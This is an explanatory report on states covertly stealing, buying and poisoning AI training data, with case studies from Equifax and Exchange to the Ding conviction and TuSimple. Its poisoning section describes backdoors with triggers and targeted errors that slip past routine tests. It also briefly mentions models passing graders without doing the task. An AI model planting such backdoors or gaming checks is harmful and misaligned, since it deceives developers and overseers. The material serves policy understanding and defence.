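# Covert acquisition and poisoning of AI training data by states

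## What would an intelligence service want with training data?

Training data is the material from which an artificial intelligence (AI) model learns, including text, images, computer code, labels, recordings and simulated practice tasks. A government has two reasons to target it secretly. Good data can improve the country's own AI, and corrupting a rival's data may make the rival's AI less reliable, or wrong about one chosen thing. Computer scientists call this corruption data poisoning, which means adding or altering training data so that the resulting model behaves as the attacker wants.

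Both ideas depend on how strongly data shapes a model. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that the choice of data for the first stage of training greatly affects a system's capabilities and tendencies. How a service could use that influence depends on how developers build the model and who holds which data.

### How developers make a model from data

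A language model begins as a huge array of random numbers, called parameters or weights. Training adjusts those numbers until the model predicts text well. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) divides the process into gathering data, pretraining, two kinds of later tuning, and use.

Most companies say little about their data. The clearest worked example comes from the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory in Seattle, which published the training text of its language model Olmo 3 along with the model. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes how the team started with 252.6 billion documents from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. They threw out spam and adult sites, pages that were too short or too long, pages full of symbols or repetition, and anything not in English. That left 38.8 billion documents, two-thirds of which were exact copies of others. After removing exact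 copies, near copies and repeated boilerplate, the team had 9.7 billion, which they sorted by topic and graded for quality with software. The final mix contained 3.15 billion web documents, about one for every eighty collected.

An item's inclusion probability is the chance that it ends up in a final training set after being placed on the web. One in eighty is probably too low an estimate for a carefully written page in English, because most of the discarded material was copies, junk and text in other languages.

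Pretraining is the first and largest stage, in which the model learns to predict each next token (a word or a piece of one) in the collected text. Olmo 3 trained on up to 5.9 trillion tokens, of which 76% came from web pages, 14% from academic PDFs and 7% from code. Training the larger version, including two short follow-on stages, took about 47 days on up to 1,024 specialised chips. *From Tokens To Agents* (2026) explains that the result, called a base model, writes fluently but treats an instruction as text to continue rather than a command to carry out.

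Post-training turns the base model into something useful. Developers show it instructions paired with good answers. They also ask people to compare answers, train a separate "reward model" to predict which answers people prefer, and adjust the language model towards answers that score well. More recently they have added practice on tasks that a computer can check, such as fixing a program until its tests pass. Post-training uses far less data than pretraining. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) gives 45 billion tokens for Olmo 3's post-training, under 1% of the pretraining total. But according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), recent gains in capability have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computing when models are used, and less from making models larger.

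Developers test the model before release, usually on questions with known answers, but this is a weak check on poisoning. In *Data Poisoning Primer*, written for Israel's Institute for National Security Studies, Hershkovitz (2026) points out that a well-designed attack doesn't affect performance on clean test data, so a poisoned model can pass every routine check.

Finally, the company builds the model into a product, often with a search tool. A page the tool fetches can affect one answer without changing the model's weights. This is retrieval, which is easy to confuse with training when a chatbot repeats propaganda. The company can still use user feedback and fresh data in later rounds of training.

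### Which data is scarce, and who holds it

An intelligence service that could steal a finished model might still want the training data, because a stolen model is a snapshot and the data can go into every later model the service builds. Sherman (2025), in *Securing data in the AI supply chain*, lists seven components that need protection, including training data, testing data, model designs and model weights, and warns policymakers against focusing only on whichever one is in fashion.

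Public web text is the least attractive training data to steal, since anyone can download it, but it may not stay plentiful relative to demand. *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2024) estimated the usable stock of public human-written text at around 300 trillion tokens, about fifty times what Olmo 3 trained on, and projected that developers would exhaust it between 2026 and 2032. Computing power is still growing faster than the supply of text, and heavy repetition of the same text makes models worse, as *Demystifying Training-Time Augmentation for Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) recounts. Text that is not on the open web therefore becomes more valuable, as does knowledge of which public text to keep. Companies guard that knowledge closely.

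Olmo 3's training mix gives a rough indication of which data is scarce. The team used only a little over half of the web text in its pool, but trained on its selected code about three times and its mathematical web pages more than four times. So good public code is less abundant than public code in general, and companies keep much more code in private repositories that web crawlers cannot reach.

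Expert-written answers and preference labels (records of which answer people preferred) are scarcer still, because somebody has to pay a doctor or a programmer to produce them. Both the AI laboratories and the contractors that recruit the experts hold them. The laboratories' orders to these contractors are also sensitive, and would presumably interest an intelligence service, because they reveal which data the laboratories want most. The research firm SemiAnalysis reports that several laboratories mostly stopped using the contractor Scale AI after Meta absorbed most of it, to keep Meta from learning this.

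Task environments are the newest item on the list. An environment is a simulated workplace, such as a copy of a spreadsheet program, and each task in it comes with an automatic grader that checks whether the model succeeded. Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people in this trade for the research group Epoch AI. The interviewees mostly put the price at $200 to $2,000 per task, though a faithful copy of a complex product such as Slack could cost around $300,000. Good tasks are hard to produce because models find ways to pass the grader without doing the task, and fixing that takes many rounds of work. Specialist start-ups, older data contractors and the laboratories all build environments. Exclusive rights cost four to five times as much as shared ones, so several laboratories may well be training on the same tasks. A thief would then have more places to steal from, and one sabotaged grader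 could affect more than one model.

The open web has no good substitute for the sensor and targeting records (radar tracks, drone video and strike records) that armed forces and their suppliers accumulate. Bresnick and Probasco (2026), in *The Data Is the Target*, describe how the United States has used its Maven Smart System for targeting decisions in the Iran conflict, and how Russia, China and Israel are adopting their own decision-support systems. They argue that this reliance on data makes it possible to corrupt data as a military strategy. This need not involve training, since false sensor readings can also mislead a sound model while it is running.

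Hospitals, insurers, research biobanks and genetic-testing firms hold many health and genomic records, but these are stored separately under privacy rules, and large linked collections are rare. An intelligence service could use such a collection to train medical and biological models and to learn about particular people. The trained model may also reveal information about the people in the data. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, describes attacks that establish whether a given person's record was in the training set, a technique that began with genomic data.

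The outputs of other models are the easiest training data to obtain. Training one model on the outputs of another is called distillation, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that researchers have produced highly capable models this way from as few as 1,000 examples. Anyone with an account can generate plenty of outputs, although the company that runs the original model can limit or forbid distillation. Distillation needs a better model to copy from, so it helps a country catch up more than it helps it take the lead.

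### Getting data and spoiling it

A state can advance its own AI by stealing data, buying it, or extracting it from someone else's model by asking that model large numbers of questions. Sellers include data brokers, which are companies that collect and sell data about people or organisations, and much of this buying is legal. To degrade a rival's AI through its training, a state has to corrupt the data that AI learns from.

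Acquiring and poisoning training data overlap in practice. Some attacks in NIST's survey assume the attacker knows the victim's training data and methods, and theft is one way to learn them. A company that sells data to a laboratory is also well placed to supply poisoned data.

Encryption and access controls protect a dataset from theft, but as Sherman observes, they do little against poisoning, because the developer willingly collects the poisoned material. To defend against poisoning, a developer needs some way to filter out bad examples. It also helps to have provenance, a record of where data came from and what anyone has done to it since.

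Stealing data is espionage, while secretly sabotaging a rival's model is closer to what US law calls covert action, which is activity to influence conditions abroad in which the government intends to hide its role.

### What a poisoner can aim for

NIST and Hershkovitz both distinguish three goals.

An attacker may want to make a model worse at everything. Researchers did this to an email spam filter that learned from examples of spam. They wrote spam containing long runs of words from legitimate mail, so the filter learned to treat those words as suspicious and began to discard genuine messages. If a filter does this often enough, its owner will switch it off. This kind of damage is the easiest to notice because it tends to show up in ordinary performance figures.

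The attacker may instead want one specific error and normal behaviour everywhere else. A chatbot might answer every question about household medicines correctly except those about the safe dose of one. NIST records a real incident of roughly this type, in which someone caused VirusTotal to misclassify a ransomware family by submitting many similar samples of it through a virus-sharing platform.

A backdoor is hidden behaviour that appears only in response to a trigger the attacker has chosen, which can be a word, an image feature or a situation. In the first published version, from 2017, researchers added a small patch to some training images and changed the labels on those images. The model learned to connect the patch with the false label and then misclassified any picture containing it. Other researchers did the same to face recognition, using sunglasses and earrings as triggers. An office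 door camera with such a backdoor might identify everyone correctly except a visitor wearing the trigger glasses.

NIST considers such attacks generally hard to mount in the real world, because the attacker needs some control over training. The real cases it lists all involved systems that kept learning from whatever the public sent them. They include Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that Twitter users corrupted in under 24 hours in 2016, and Gmail's spam filter, which attackers sent millions of emails. Large language models mostly do not update this way, but their developers gather vast amounts of text from strangers, and experiments suggest that poisoning a very small share of the training set can be enough for an attack to succeed.

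### When it counts as a state's work

Hershkovitz names nation-states, state-aligned groups, criminals, business competitors and insiders as plausible poisoners of training data, and mostly the same actors might steal it. In many of the hard cases, a company has its own commercial reasons to act and a government benefits, so it helps to ask what the state itself did.

| Who acts | The state's part |
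| --- | --- |
| An intelligence service's own staff | Plans and runs the operation |
| A contractor or front company | Sets the task and pays for it |
| A company or group with motives of its own | Gives direction or help, or asks for the results |
| A company or group with motives of its own | Knows and lets it happen |
| A company, criminal or insider | None; the state does not know |

The top two rows are state intelligence activity by any reasonable definition, and the bottom row is not, even if the culprit is a citizen of a rival country. In between, "state-linked" is a fair description only if the report also says whether the state directed the act or merely tolerated it. A government's power to demand a company's data does not show that it has done so.

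### Four grades of evidence

Claims about states and training data vary a great deal in how well anyone has established them. Four grades cover most of the ground:

- Documented: a court has convicted someone, a participant has admitted the act, or outsiders can inspect the material for themselves.
- Officially alleged: a government, a prosecutor or the company affected has made the accusation on the record, but the evidence is secret or no court has tested it. An indictment belongs here.
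- Shown in an experiment: researchers have made it work under controlled conditions.
- Only argued to be possible: the reasoning may be good, but nobody has publicly done it.

Each claim about an episode gets its own grade, because investigators can document a theft while the government's part in it remains an allegation.

The summary of Hershkovitz's primer describes data poisoning as "no longer a hypothetical vulnerability", and Hershkovitz supports this with four cases. The corruption of Microsoft's chatbot Tay is documented, but ordinary internet users did it. The case about dosing the blood thinner warfarin comes from a 2018 study, and the one about Wikipedia and the image collection LAION comes from researchers' demonstrations. In the fourth, a Russian-linked network called Pravda placed material in open sources, including Wikipedia, where developers may later collect it. Hershkovitz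 later says that attacks on the training of deployed language models remain largely theoretical. Both statements can be true because none of the four is a documented case of a state changing a deployed model through its training data.

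## Have states stolen data to train AI?

States have stolen data in bulk, but it is much less clear whether any of them did so to train AI. US officials say hackers working for the Chinese government took records on hundreds of millions of people, and some believe AI was part of the reason. They mostly infer this from the size of the thefts and China's ambitions in AI, so the strength of that inference depends largely on what the hackers took and what else it could be used for.

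### Four thefts of personal records

The best-known thefts date from 2014 to 2018. NPR's *China's Microsoft Hack May Have Had A Bigger Purpose Than Just Spying* (2021) gives these figures for them:

| Victim | What the hackers took | Scale |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Office of Personnel Management, the US government's personnel agency | Files from background investigations | 21.5 million records |
| Anthem, a health insurer | Names, birth dates and Social Security numbers | 78 million people |
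| Equifax, a credit-reporting agency | Credit information | 147.9 million people |
| Starwood, a hotel group owned by Marriott | Reservations, credit card and passport details | About 500 million people |

Sources differ slightly on how many people were affected. Leland Miller, a member of the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress on China, said at a hearing that the personnel agency had lost data on 22.5 million people (hearing transcript, *Taking a Bigger Byte*, 2026).

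Nobody seriously disputes that the thefts happened, and Equifax and Starwood announced their own losses. Officials have accused China of involvement, in most detail for Equifax. In a 2020 speech, *Attorney General William P. Barr Announces Indictment of Four Members*, Barr set out charges against four officers of the People's Liberation Army, China's military. Prosecutors said the officers got in through a flaw in the website Equifax used for resolving disputes, then spent weeks exploring the network and collecting passwords before copying the data, including at least 10 million driver's licence numbers. The officers allegedly also took the designs of Equifax's databases, which prosecutors counted as trade secrets.

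In the same speech, Barr blamed China for the other three thefts. He said the stolen data "can feed China's development of artificial intelligence tools" and help spies select their targets. He was describing possible uses of the data and did not say that China had trained anything on it.

### The Microsoft Exchange hack

US officials went further after a hack in 2021. That January, Steven Adair, founder of the security company Volexity, noticed someone downloading emails from a client's email server, which ran Microsoft Exchange. The intruders had used a handful of coding errors in Exchange to take control of the server. Microsoft at first knew of only a couple of dozen victims, but the number shot up at the end of February, and hackers took data from tens of thousands of organisations, including dentists' offices and school districts. The White House and Microsoft blamed hackers backed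 by the Chinese government, which denied the accusation.

Officials told NPR they believed the hack served China's AI programme. A dentist's email is of little obvious use to a spy, so they thought the hackers wanted data for its own sake, and as much of it as possible. The Chinese Communist Party had also made AI a national priority in 2017, with a plan to train computer scientists and amass data to train algorithms. The hackers already had the exact, non-public email addresses of people who ran Exchange servers. Tom Burt, a Microsoft vice president, thought the hackers must have built a massive database from earlier thefts and found the addresses there.

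Burt's point suggests that Chinese hackers pool what they steal and reuse it, but looking up an email address doesn't require AI, let alone a newly trained model. The indiscriminate hacking also has possible explanations unrelated to AI. Chang Kawaguchi, a security chief at Microsoft, pointed out that hackers can use a small company as a way into a bigger one. Microsoft also saw several known Chinese groups, and many unknown ones, using the same flaws at the same time. That looks more like a rush to get in before companies fixed their servers than a single project to assemble a dataset. Kiersten Todt, a former head of a US cybersecurity commission, favoured the AI explanation but told NPR that "we don't know what the Chinese are building".

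### Phone networks and hackers for hire

Western investigators use the name Salt Typhoon for a group of Chinese state-sponsored hackers who broke into telephone companies in the United States, Canada and elsewhere. In *Taking a Bigger Byte*, written testimony for the same hearing, Lin (2026) recounts US statements that the hackers wanted call records and the contents of selected communications. Call records show who contacts whom, when and from where. Such data could in principle be used to train a model to recognise networks of associates.

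Lin, though, describes a different motive. Lin argues that the hackers in campaigns like Salt Typhoon want to stay inside the network, learn how it works and keep the option of disrupting it in a crisis, rather than take a dataset and leave. Lin is not a disinterested source, since Lin runs a cyber company and used the hearing to urge Congress to support continuous offensive operations against Chinese hackers. But Lin has no obvious reason to play down a link to AI, and argues for one elsewhere in the testimony.

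Charges US prosecutors brought in March 2025 give a better view of what Chinese agencies pay for. The Department of Justice's *Justice Department Charges 12 Chinese Contract Hackers and Law Enforcement Officers* lists the defendants as two officers of the Ministry of Public Security (China's national police), employees of a company called i-Soon, and members of the hacking group APT27. According to the department, the company sometimes employed more than 100 people and earned tens of millions of dollars. Its alleged victims included the US Defense Intelligence Agency, the Department of Commerce and a New York newspaper that opposes the Chinese Communist Party.

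In the i-Soon indictment, the Department of Justice alleges that the company worked for at least 43 bureaus of China's police ministry and its main civilian intelligence service, the Ministry of State Security, and charged them about $10,000 to $75,000 for each email inbox it broke into, plus extra for analysing the contents. At those rates, a thousand inboxes would cost $10 million to $75 million. A customer might pay that for information about particular people, but not for ordinary English text to train a model.

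APT27's members seem to have been more entrepreneurial. The two men charged in the APT27 case, Zhou Shuai and Yin Kecheng, both had ties to Shanghai Heiying, a cybersecurity company that Zhou founded in 2010 and that employed Yin. The Treasury Department imposed sanctions on the company. According to Lin, the i-Soon and APT27 cases together show that some hackers worked both on state orders and on their own initiative, then sold data or access to several government customers. Both groups are therefore state-linked, but an agency that only bought stolen data afterwards may have had no plan for it when the hacker took it.

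### What China accuses the United States of

China makes similar accusations, though less often in public. Outlook Business' *China Says US Exploited Microsoft Exchange Flaw to Breach Its Defense Firms* reports that China's Cyber Security Association accuses US-linked hackers of using flaws in Exchange to break into a major Chinese defence contractor, staying for nearly a year and stealing military data.

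By the standard applied to the Chinese cases, this accusation is untested. It is also less specific than the Equifax indictment, in which prosecutors named four officers and described their route through the network. But it is not implausible, since a defence contractor is a conventional target for any intelligence service, and Barr acknowledged in the Equifax speech that the United States has always gathered intelligence. He objected mainly to the indiscriminate theft of civilians' data. Military data could be more useful than credit records for training AI, but having it would not prove that the United States had trained a model on it, just as the Equifax theft does not prove that China trained one on the stolen records.

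### From holding the data to training on it

Saying that stolen data "feeds" AI can mean either that an agency trains a model on the data or that it uses a finished model to search the data. Lin told the commission that China is stealing data to build "an AI-enabled intelligence and targeting architecture", and cited Israel's operations against Iranian leaders as an example of what an intelligence service can do when it combines hacking, collection and analysis. An agency could do all of this without training a model on stolen data.

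The stolen records are also mostly the wrong kind of data for building a general-purpose model. Lin lists what would help a developer: source code, labelled data, text from specialist fields, evaluation sets (the questions developers use to test models) and operational records. A language model would learn almost nothing from a list of names and Social Security numbers. The Exchange emails would be more useful because they include a lot of ordinary business writing and attached documents that never appeared on the web, but a developer would have to sort through a huge amount of junk.

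Personal records could be good training data for a narrower purpose. Suppose an intelligence service wants to pick out American officials with secret jobs from among millions of hotel guests. The files from the personnel agency identify many people with security clearances. If the service matched those people to their hotel bookings and credit histories, it would have a large set of labelled examples. A model trained on them might learn which patterns of travel and spending are typical of people with clearances, and the service could then run it on everyone else. This would require no secret breakthrough and would make the four thefts more valuable together than separately, but so far it has only been argued to be possible.

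China has a motive to take data for AI. According to Lin, the US intelligence agencies assess that China is trying to become the most influential AI power by 2030 and uses "licit and illicit" means, including hacking. That assessment is about acquiring technology in general and does not show that China has trained models on stolen records. *Chinese Acquisition of AI Technology* (Lohn 2026), also testimony to the commission, describes China's incentives as mixed. Its government blocks American AI services and has been reluctant to buy American chips, partly to protect its own industry and partly for fear of depending on a rival. Chinese companies nevertheless smuggle chips, and the three leading American developers accuse China of training copies on their models' outputs. China also buys data from commercial vendors, and for models of human behaviour it can already collect data on more than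 a billion people at home.

Counterintelligence explains the choice of targets better than AI training does, because the hackers chose the records a recruiter of spies would most want. William Evanina, a former director of the US National Counterintelligence and Security Center, asked NPR's reporter to imagine a Chinese officer with someone's clearance file, medical insurance records, hotel stays, mortgage and credit score. The officer would know whom to approach, where to find them and whether they needed money. Evanina called the Equifax breach one of the Chinese Communist Party's greatest counterintelligence successes.

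Both explanations could be true. Files are easy to copy, so data stolen in 2015 to catch spies could have ended up in a training set years later. This is probably the best argument for taking the AI claim seriously. But it shows only that a government could have reused the data and might have been tempted to, which is equally true of any government with a large collection of stolen data.

A procurement record would be much better evidence than inference, for example a ministry's request to a company for a model trained on American credit files, or a contractor's invoice for building one. Testimony from someone who worked on such a model would also help. Prosecutors quote i-Soon's prices for breaking into inboxes and analysing their contents, but the analysis may or may not have involved AI. Barr, Lohn and the officials NPR interviewed do not name any model trained on the stolen records. This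 is only weak evidence that none exists, since an intelligence service would be unlikely to announce one.

### The engineer who took Google's AI secrets

The closest criminal case involves theft from an AI developer. Linwei Ding, who joined Google as a software engineer in 2019, copied more than two thousand pages of confidential material to a personal cloud account between May 2022 and April 2023, according to the Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*. During that time he discussed becoming chief technology officer of one Chinese start-up and began founding another. He told potential investors that he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology. He downloaded the files to his own computer less than two weeks before resigning in December 2023.

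In January 2026, a San Francisco jury convicted Ding on seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage, which requires intending or knowing that the theft will benefit a foreign government. An FBI official called it the first conviction for economic espionage involving AI. In August, Judge Vince Chhabria threw out all seven espionage counts but let the theft counts stand (Reuters, *Ex-Google engineer's conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned*, 2026).

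To link Ding to the Chinese state, prosecutors relied on his own plans. He had applied to a government-sponsored talent programme in Shanghai, promising to help China reach an international level in computing power. Prosecutors also argued that he meant to help two state-controlled entities develop a supercomputer and chips. Ding's lawyer told the jury that Ding never used, transferred or tried to sell the documents, according to Bloomberg Government's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer's Intent* (2026).

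Judge Chhabria found no sign that Ding's colleagues in China worked for the government, or that Ding meant to give it the secrets. MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026) quotes the judge as writing that by late 2023 Ding had merely formed "an intent to make money off the Chinese government". That is different from working for the government, and Ding had done most of the copying months earlier.

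On September 1, Chhabria sentenced Ding to a year in prison less one day and ordered him to pay nearly $190,000 in restitution (Miller, 2026, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*). Ding is appealing. In October, the US government sanctioned Ding's company and four entities belonging to an investment firm (VOA Chinese, 2026, *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets*). The law behind the sanctions covers anyone who takes part in or benefits from a significant theft of American trade secrets, so the sanctions don't give new support to the claim that Ding was working for the state.

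The secrets that the Department of Justice describes concern Google's custom AI chips, its systems built from graphics processors, the software that makes thousands of chips work together, and a network card. They would help someone build the computing infrastructure to train models, but none of them is a dataset, so that person would still need training data.

The case does show that an employee could copy a lot of sensitive material and still work at the company eight months after the last upload. Whether the same method would work for training data depends on the size of the dataset. At roughly four characters per token, the pretraining text of Olmo 3, an openly published model, takes up more than 20 terabytes, which would be hard to move unnoticed. Its post-training data would take up less than 200 gigabytes and fit on a memory stick. The rules a developer uses to filter web text might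 fill a few pages. Some of the material a rival would most want is therefore also the easiest for an insider to steal.

### Companies that supply training data

A state seeking training data has more reason to target the contractors who produce it for AI laboratories than a credit agency or a hotel chain. The contractors' experts have already written and graded answers in the format a developer needs. One such contractor, Mercor, reportedly suffered a breach in 2026. Calling such a breach state theft of training data would require evidence that the intruders copied training material, not just the personal details of the people who wrote it, and that they worked for a government or passed the data to one. Criminals also have plenty of reason to break into these companies, because they can threaten to publish what they find.

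A data supplier may also be easier to steal from than its customers. Lohn describes even the leading American AI developers as relative newcomers with little experience of sophisticated espionage, and a young contractor that relies on thousands of outside experts probably has even less experience. If the contractor works for several developers, one break-in could expose material from all of them.

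Lohn expects other companies to become better targets as well. Stolen blueprints for an extreme ultraviolet lithography machine, which prints the circuits on advanced chips, have limited value because the knowledge of how to keep the machine running is in the heads of engineers with decades of experience. Companies are now writing down this kind of knowledge so that AI agents can use it. A hacker can then copy it, and a rival can train a model on it.

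## What can a state buy or collect through ordinary business?

Much of the data a hacker might steal is also for sale, or reaches foreign companies through investments, research projects and everyday products. Lin lists data brokers, advertising markets, cloud services, research partnerships, genomic collaborations and connected vehicles among the ways to get data without hacking. Most of this business is legal, and most people in it want to make money rather than help a government. It is therefore easier to find out what data was sold or shared than whether a state wanted it or whether anyone trained a model on it.

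### Personal data from brokers and advertisers

Data brokers collect personal information from public records, code they place in mobile apps, and companies that sell data on their customers. Online advertising is another source. When someone opens an app that shows ads, an advertising exchange typically sends details of the phone, sometimes including its location, to many companies that might bid to show an ad. The companies that lose the auction see those details too.

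Sherman, Barton and colleagues at Duke University tested how easily a foreign buyer could get such data in *Data Brokers and the Sale of Data on U.S. Military Personnel* (2023), with funding from the US Military Academy. They searched 533 brokers' websites for "military" and "veteran" and got more than 14,000 hits. They then contacted 12 US brokers and bought data from three, first through a US web domain and then again through a .asia domain with an internet address in Singapore.

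The records cost between $0.12 and $0.32 per person, and every dataset named individuals. One broker sold the supposed Asian buyer a file on 5,048 service members for about $1,260. Some of them were selected because they lived around bases such as Fort Bragg and Quantico. The file included their home addresses, net worth, religion, credit ratings and the ages of their children. Another dataset, bought through the US domain, listed health conditions.

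The brokers' checks varied a lot. Two refused to sell because the team had no website and was not a "verified" company, and one seller of location data said it would not sell data around military sites. Another broker said it would have to verify the team's identity unless they paid by wire transfer. They did, and the broker sent the data without asking who they were.

The study shows that a foreign-looking buyer could get the data in 2023, but not that a foreign government did. The test was slightly easier than a real spy's task because the payments were marked as coming from Duke, and a broker might have been warier of a buyer in Beijing than of one in Singapore.

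Training AI is only a presumed use of these records, as it is of the stolen personnel files. A spy recruiter could simply read the records. *Myth Busters*, a guide by the law firm Jenner & Block to newer US rules on data sales, lists stopping adversaries from improving their AI among the rules' purposes. That is a reason for precaution, but little evidence of what anyone has trained.

### What the United States now forbids

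Two measures have changed the market since the Duke study. The first is a 2024 law that restricts brokers from giving sensitive data on Americans to certain foreign entities. Venable's *Data Brokers and Their Partners Navigate New Compliance Regimes* (2026) reports that the Federal Trade Commission has sent brokers letters about this law and found that some of them were offering information on whether a person was in the armed forces. So at least part of what the Duke team bought was still for sale, though the letters do not show that any foreign buyer got it.

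The second and broader measure is the Justice Department's Data Security Program. Anderson, Lim and Haylamaz (2026) explain in *Act before the notice arrives* that a company first checks whether the programme covers the other party to the deal. The programme names six countries of concern: China (including Hong Kong and Macau), Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia and Venezuela. It also applies to "covered persons", which include companies based in those countries, companies at least half-owned by such companies, and people who live there or work for organisations there.

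The company then looks at the data. Precise locations around sensitive government sites, and personal data linked to current or former government employees, count in any quantity. A list of soldiers with their credit ratings, like the one the Duke team bought, would fall into this group. Other data on Americans counts only in bulk, which means above a threshold that the company adds up over 12 months of dealings with the same party. The regulation sets these thresholds:

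| Data on Americans | Bulk means more than |
| --- | --- |
| Human genomic data | 100 people |
| Other biological profiles, such as proteins | 1,000 people |
| Biometric identifiers, such as fingerprints | 1,000 people |
| Precise location | 1,000 devices |
| Health records | 10,000 people |
| Financial records | 10,000 people |
| Linked identifiers, such as a device number with an email address | 100,000 people |

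Removing people's names does not take a dataset out of the programme, which makes it stricter than many state privacy laws.

Finally, the company looks at the type of deal. It may not sell covered data to a covered person, or give that person access to bulk genomic and similar data or the samples they come from. Hiring a covered person, using one as a supplier or taking investment from one is a restricted transaction if it gives that person access to covered data. The company can go ahead with a restricted transaction if it follows federal security requirements, runs a written compliance programme, pays for an independent audit every year and keeps records for ten years.

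The rule took effect on April 8, 2025. According to Orrick's *DOJ begins enforcement of its Data Security Program* (2025), the department would not prioritise civil cases before July 8 against companies making an honest effort to comply. The remaining duties, including audits, took effect on October 6. The maximum civil penalty is the greater of $377,700 or twice the value of the deal, and a deliberate violation can bring up to 20 years in prison.

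Anderson and colleagues call enforcement "active", but the cases they cite are private lawsuits in which internet users accuse advertising exchanges and Google of passing their data to companies linked to countries of concern. The programme gives individuals no right to sue, so the plaintiffs rely on a wiretap law. That law normally allows an interception if one party consents, but not if the purpose is to commit a crime or a civil wrong, and the plaintiffs argue that breaking the data rule is such a purpose. In June 2026 a judge in Illinois let one of these cases, against Index Exchange, proceed, but the court has not found that any data reached a foreign government.

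Singapore is not a country of concern, so a US broker can still sell data to an independent company there if the contract forbids passing it on to a country of concern. A front company could sign that contract and ignore it. The programme also depends on the president's emergency powers, and Lin wants Congress to make it permanent law.

US agencies buy commercial data too, and the programme does not restrict those purchases. In 2021 the Defense Intelligence Agency told Senator Ron Wyden that it bought location data from phones, including phones in the United States. The National Security Agency later acknowledged buying some records of Americans' internet traffic. A panel advising the Director of National Intelligence wrote in 2022 that commercially available data covered nearly everyone, and urged the agencies to catalogue what they were buying. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency,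 which analyses satellite images, is a clearer example of an agency buying for AI. In 2024 it announced a project worth more than $700 million to label images for training models.

The Data Security Program covers data about people and government sites. Its biggest gap for AI is that it does not cover material such as programming tasks with automatic graders or model answers to hard questions written by lawyers, which is usually worth far more to an AI developer than the data it does cover.

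### Training data made to order

American companies sell that kind of material to Chinese AI laboratories. *America Must Protect Its Training Data* (Dagher, 2026) contrasts the many export controls on chips with the lack of any policy on data suppliers such as Scale AI, Surge AI and Mercor. The newsletter Roko's Basilisk describes a machine learning conference in Seoul where the suppliers' sales teams met Chinese laboratories that had lists of the data they wanted to buy. Tencent's list covered finance, cybersecurity and self-improving AI.

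Forbes put the six largest Chinese laboratories' spending with American data-labelling companies at about $500 million a year. The figure is uncertain because, according to the same newsletter, Forbes got it from two entrepreneurs in the trade, who relied on estimates by executives at Tencent and ByteDance. EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training* adds that it covers all kinds of labelling work, with no separate estimate for simulated task environments. Barber and Denain heard from people in the business that tasks cost $200 to $2,000 each. If the laboratories spent only a tenth of the $500 million on tasks at those prices, they could buy at least 25,000 a year.

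This is the commercial route most clearly tied to AI training, because customers buy the data for that purpose. The state's role is much less clear. Tencent and ByteDance have obvious commercial reasons to buy good data, and nobody has shown that the Chinese government told them to buy it or received the results.

A supplier that works for both sides could also pass on what it learns from its customers' orders. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (2025) notes that this includes which abilities the customers want to improve. Куликова, in *Миллиардеры ИИ-рынка поссорились из-за Mercor*, reports that the founders of Micro1 and Scale AI criticised Mercor over its Chinese customers, and that Mercor's head denied helping anyone copy OpenAI's or Anthropic's models. Both critics have something to gain from the accusation because their companies compete with Mercor.

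Some of these suppliers also work for the US government. In *在华收入才占2%，美国政客也容不下* (2026), the Chinese news site Guancha (观察者网) relays American press reports that Surge AI has held small contracts with the US Army and Air Force, and that Mercor won a government contract in July 2026. Mercor reportedly gets only about 2% of its revenue from China. Representative Michael McCaul wants such companies to choose between US government contracts and helping firms the Pentagon lists as linked to China's military. People's Daily Online's *Forcing businesses to cut ties with China shows US anxiety in AI* (2026) treats the demand as a sign of American nervousness.

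Dagher argues that the government could stop the sales under existing law. A ban would probably hurt Chinese laboratories at first, since they are unlikely to pay American prices for something they could get as easily at home, but the harm might not last. Cory (2026), a trade consultant who testified at the same congressional commission hearing as Lin, says China committed in January 2025 to building data-labelling hubs across the country, with tax breaks and other financial support.

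### How TuSimple's test data reached China

TuSimple, a San Diego company that developed self-driving trucks, is a well-documented case of valuable AI data going abroad through ordinary business. It was founded by two Chinese entrepreneurs, and when it went public in April 2021, a company owned by the Chinese technology group Sina held 20% of its shares, according to FreightWaves' *US takes limited oversight of TuSimple as foreign investment probe ends*. That stake drew the attention of the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), a group of government agencies that reviews foreign investments for security risks.

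In February 2022, TuSimple signed a national security agreement with the U.S. government, promising to limit access to certain data and technology and to set up a security committee on its board. Within a week, its engineers began sending American test data, design plans and hardware schematics to Chinese partners with ties to the state-owned car industry. This account comes from the Wall Street Journal, as retold in the Daily Caller News Foundation's *EV Startup Promised To Cut China Ties*. One partner, the truck maker Foton, wanted data from TuSimple's many test drives around Texas. "They want a lot of details," an employee told a colleague in a message quoted by OODA Loop.

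Test drives are valuable because developers of self-driving systems learn from the truck's sensor recordings and from the software's mistakes. A competitor would have to run its own trucks on American roads for months to get comparable recordings. The published messages do not show whether Foton wanted the data to train a driving system or only to adapt its trucks to TuSimple's equipment.

Shareholders alleged a second route, in which insiders were passing technology to Hydron, a rival founded by TuSimple's controlling shareholder, Mo Chen. *Wilhoite, et al. v. Hou, et al*, a page by the plaintiffs' lawyers at BLB&G, says that in January 2024 a court temporarily restricted the flow of trade secrets to Hydron and to TuSimple's Chinese business. That lawsuit settled for $42.5 million. In a separate fraud case, shareholders claimed that TuSimple planned to perfect its software on American roads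 and then hand it to Hydron. FreightWaves' *TuSimple plans to settle federal fraud lawsuit for $189M* reports that the defendants denied wrongdoing. TuSimple had earlier said that it shared no self-driving technology with Hydron, according to Transport Topics' *TuSimple Says It Didn't Share Tech With China-Linked Hydron*.

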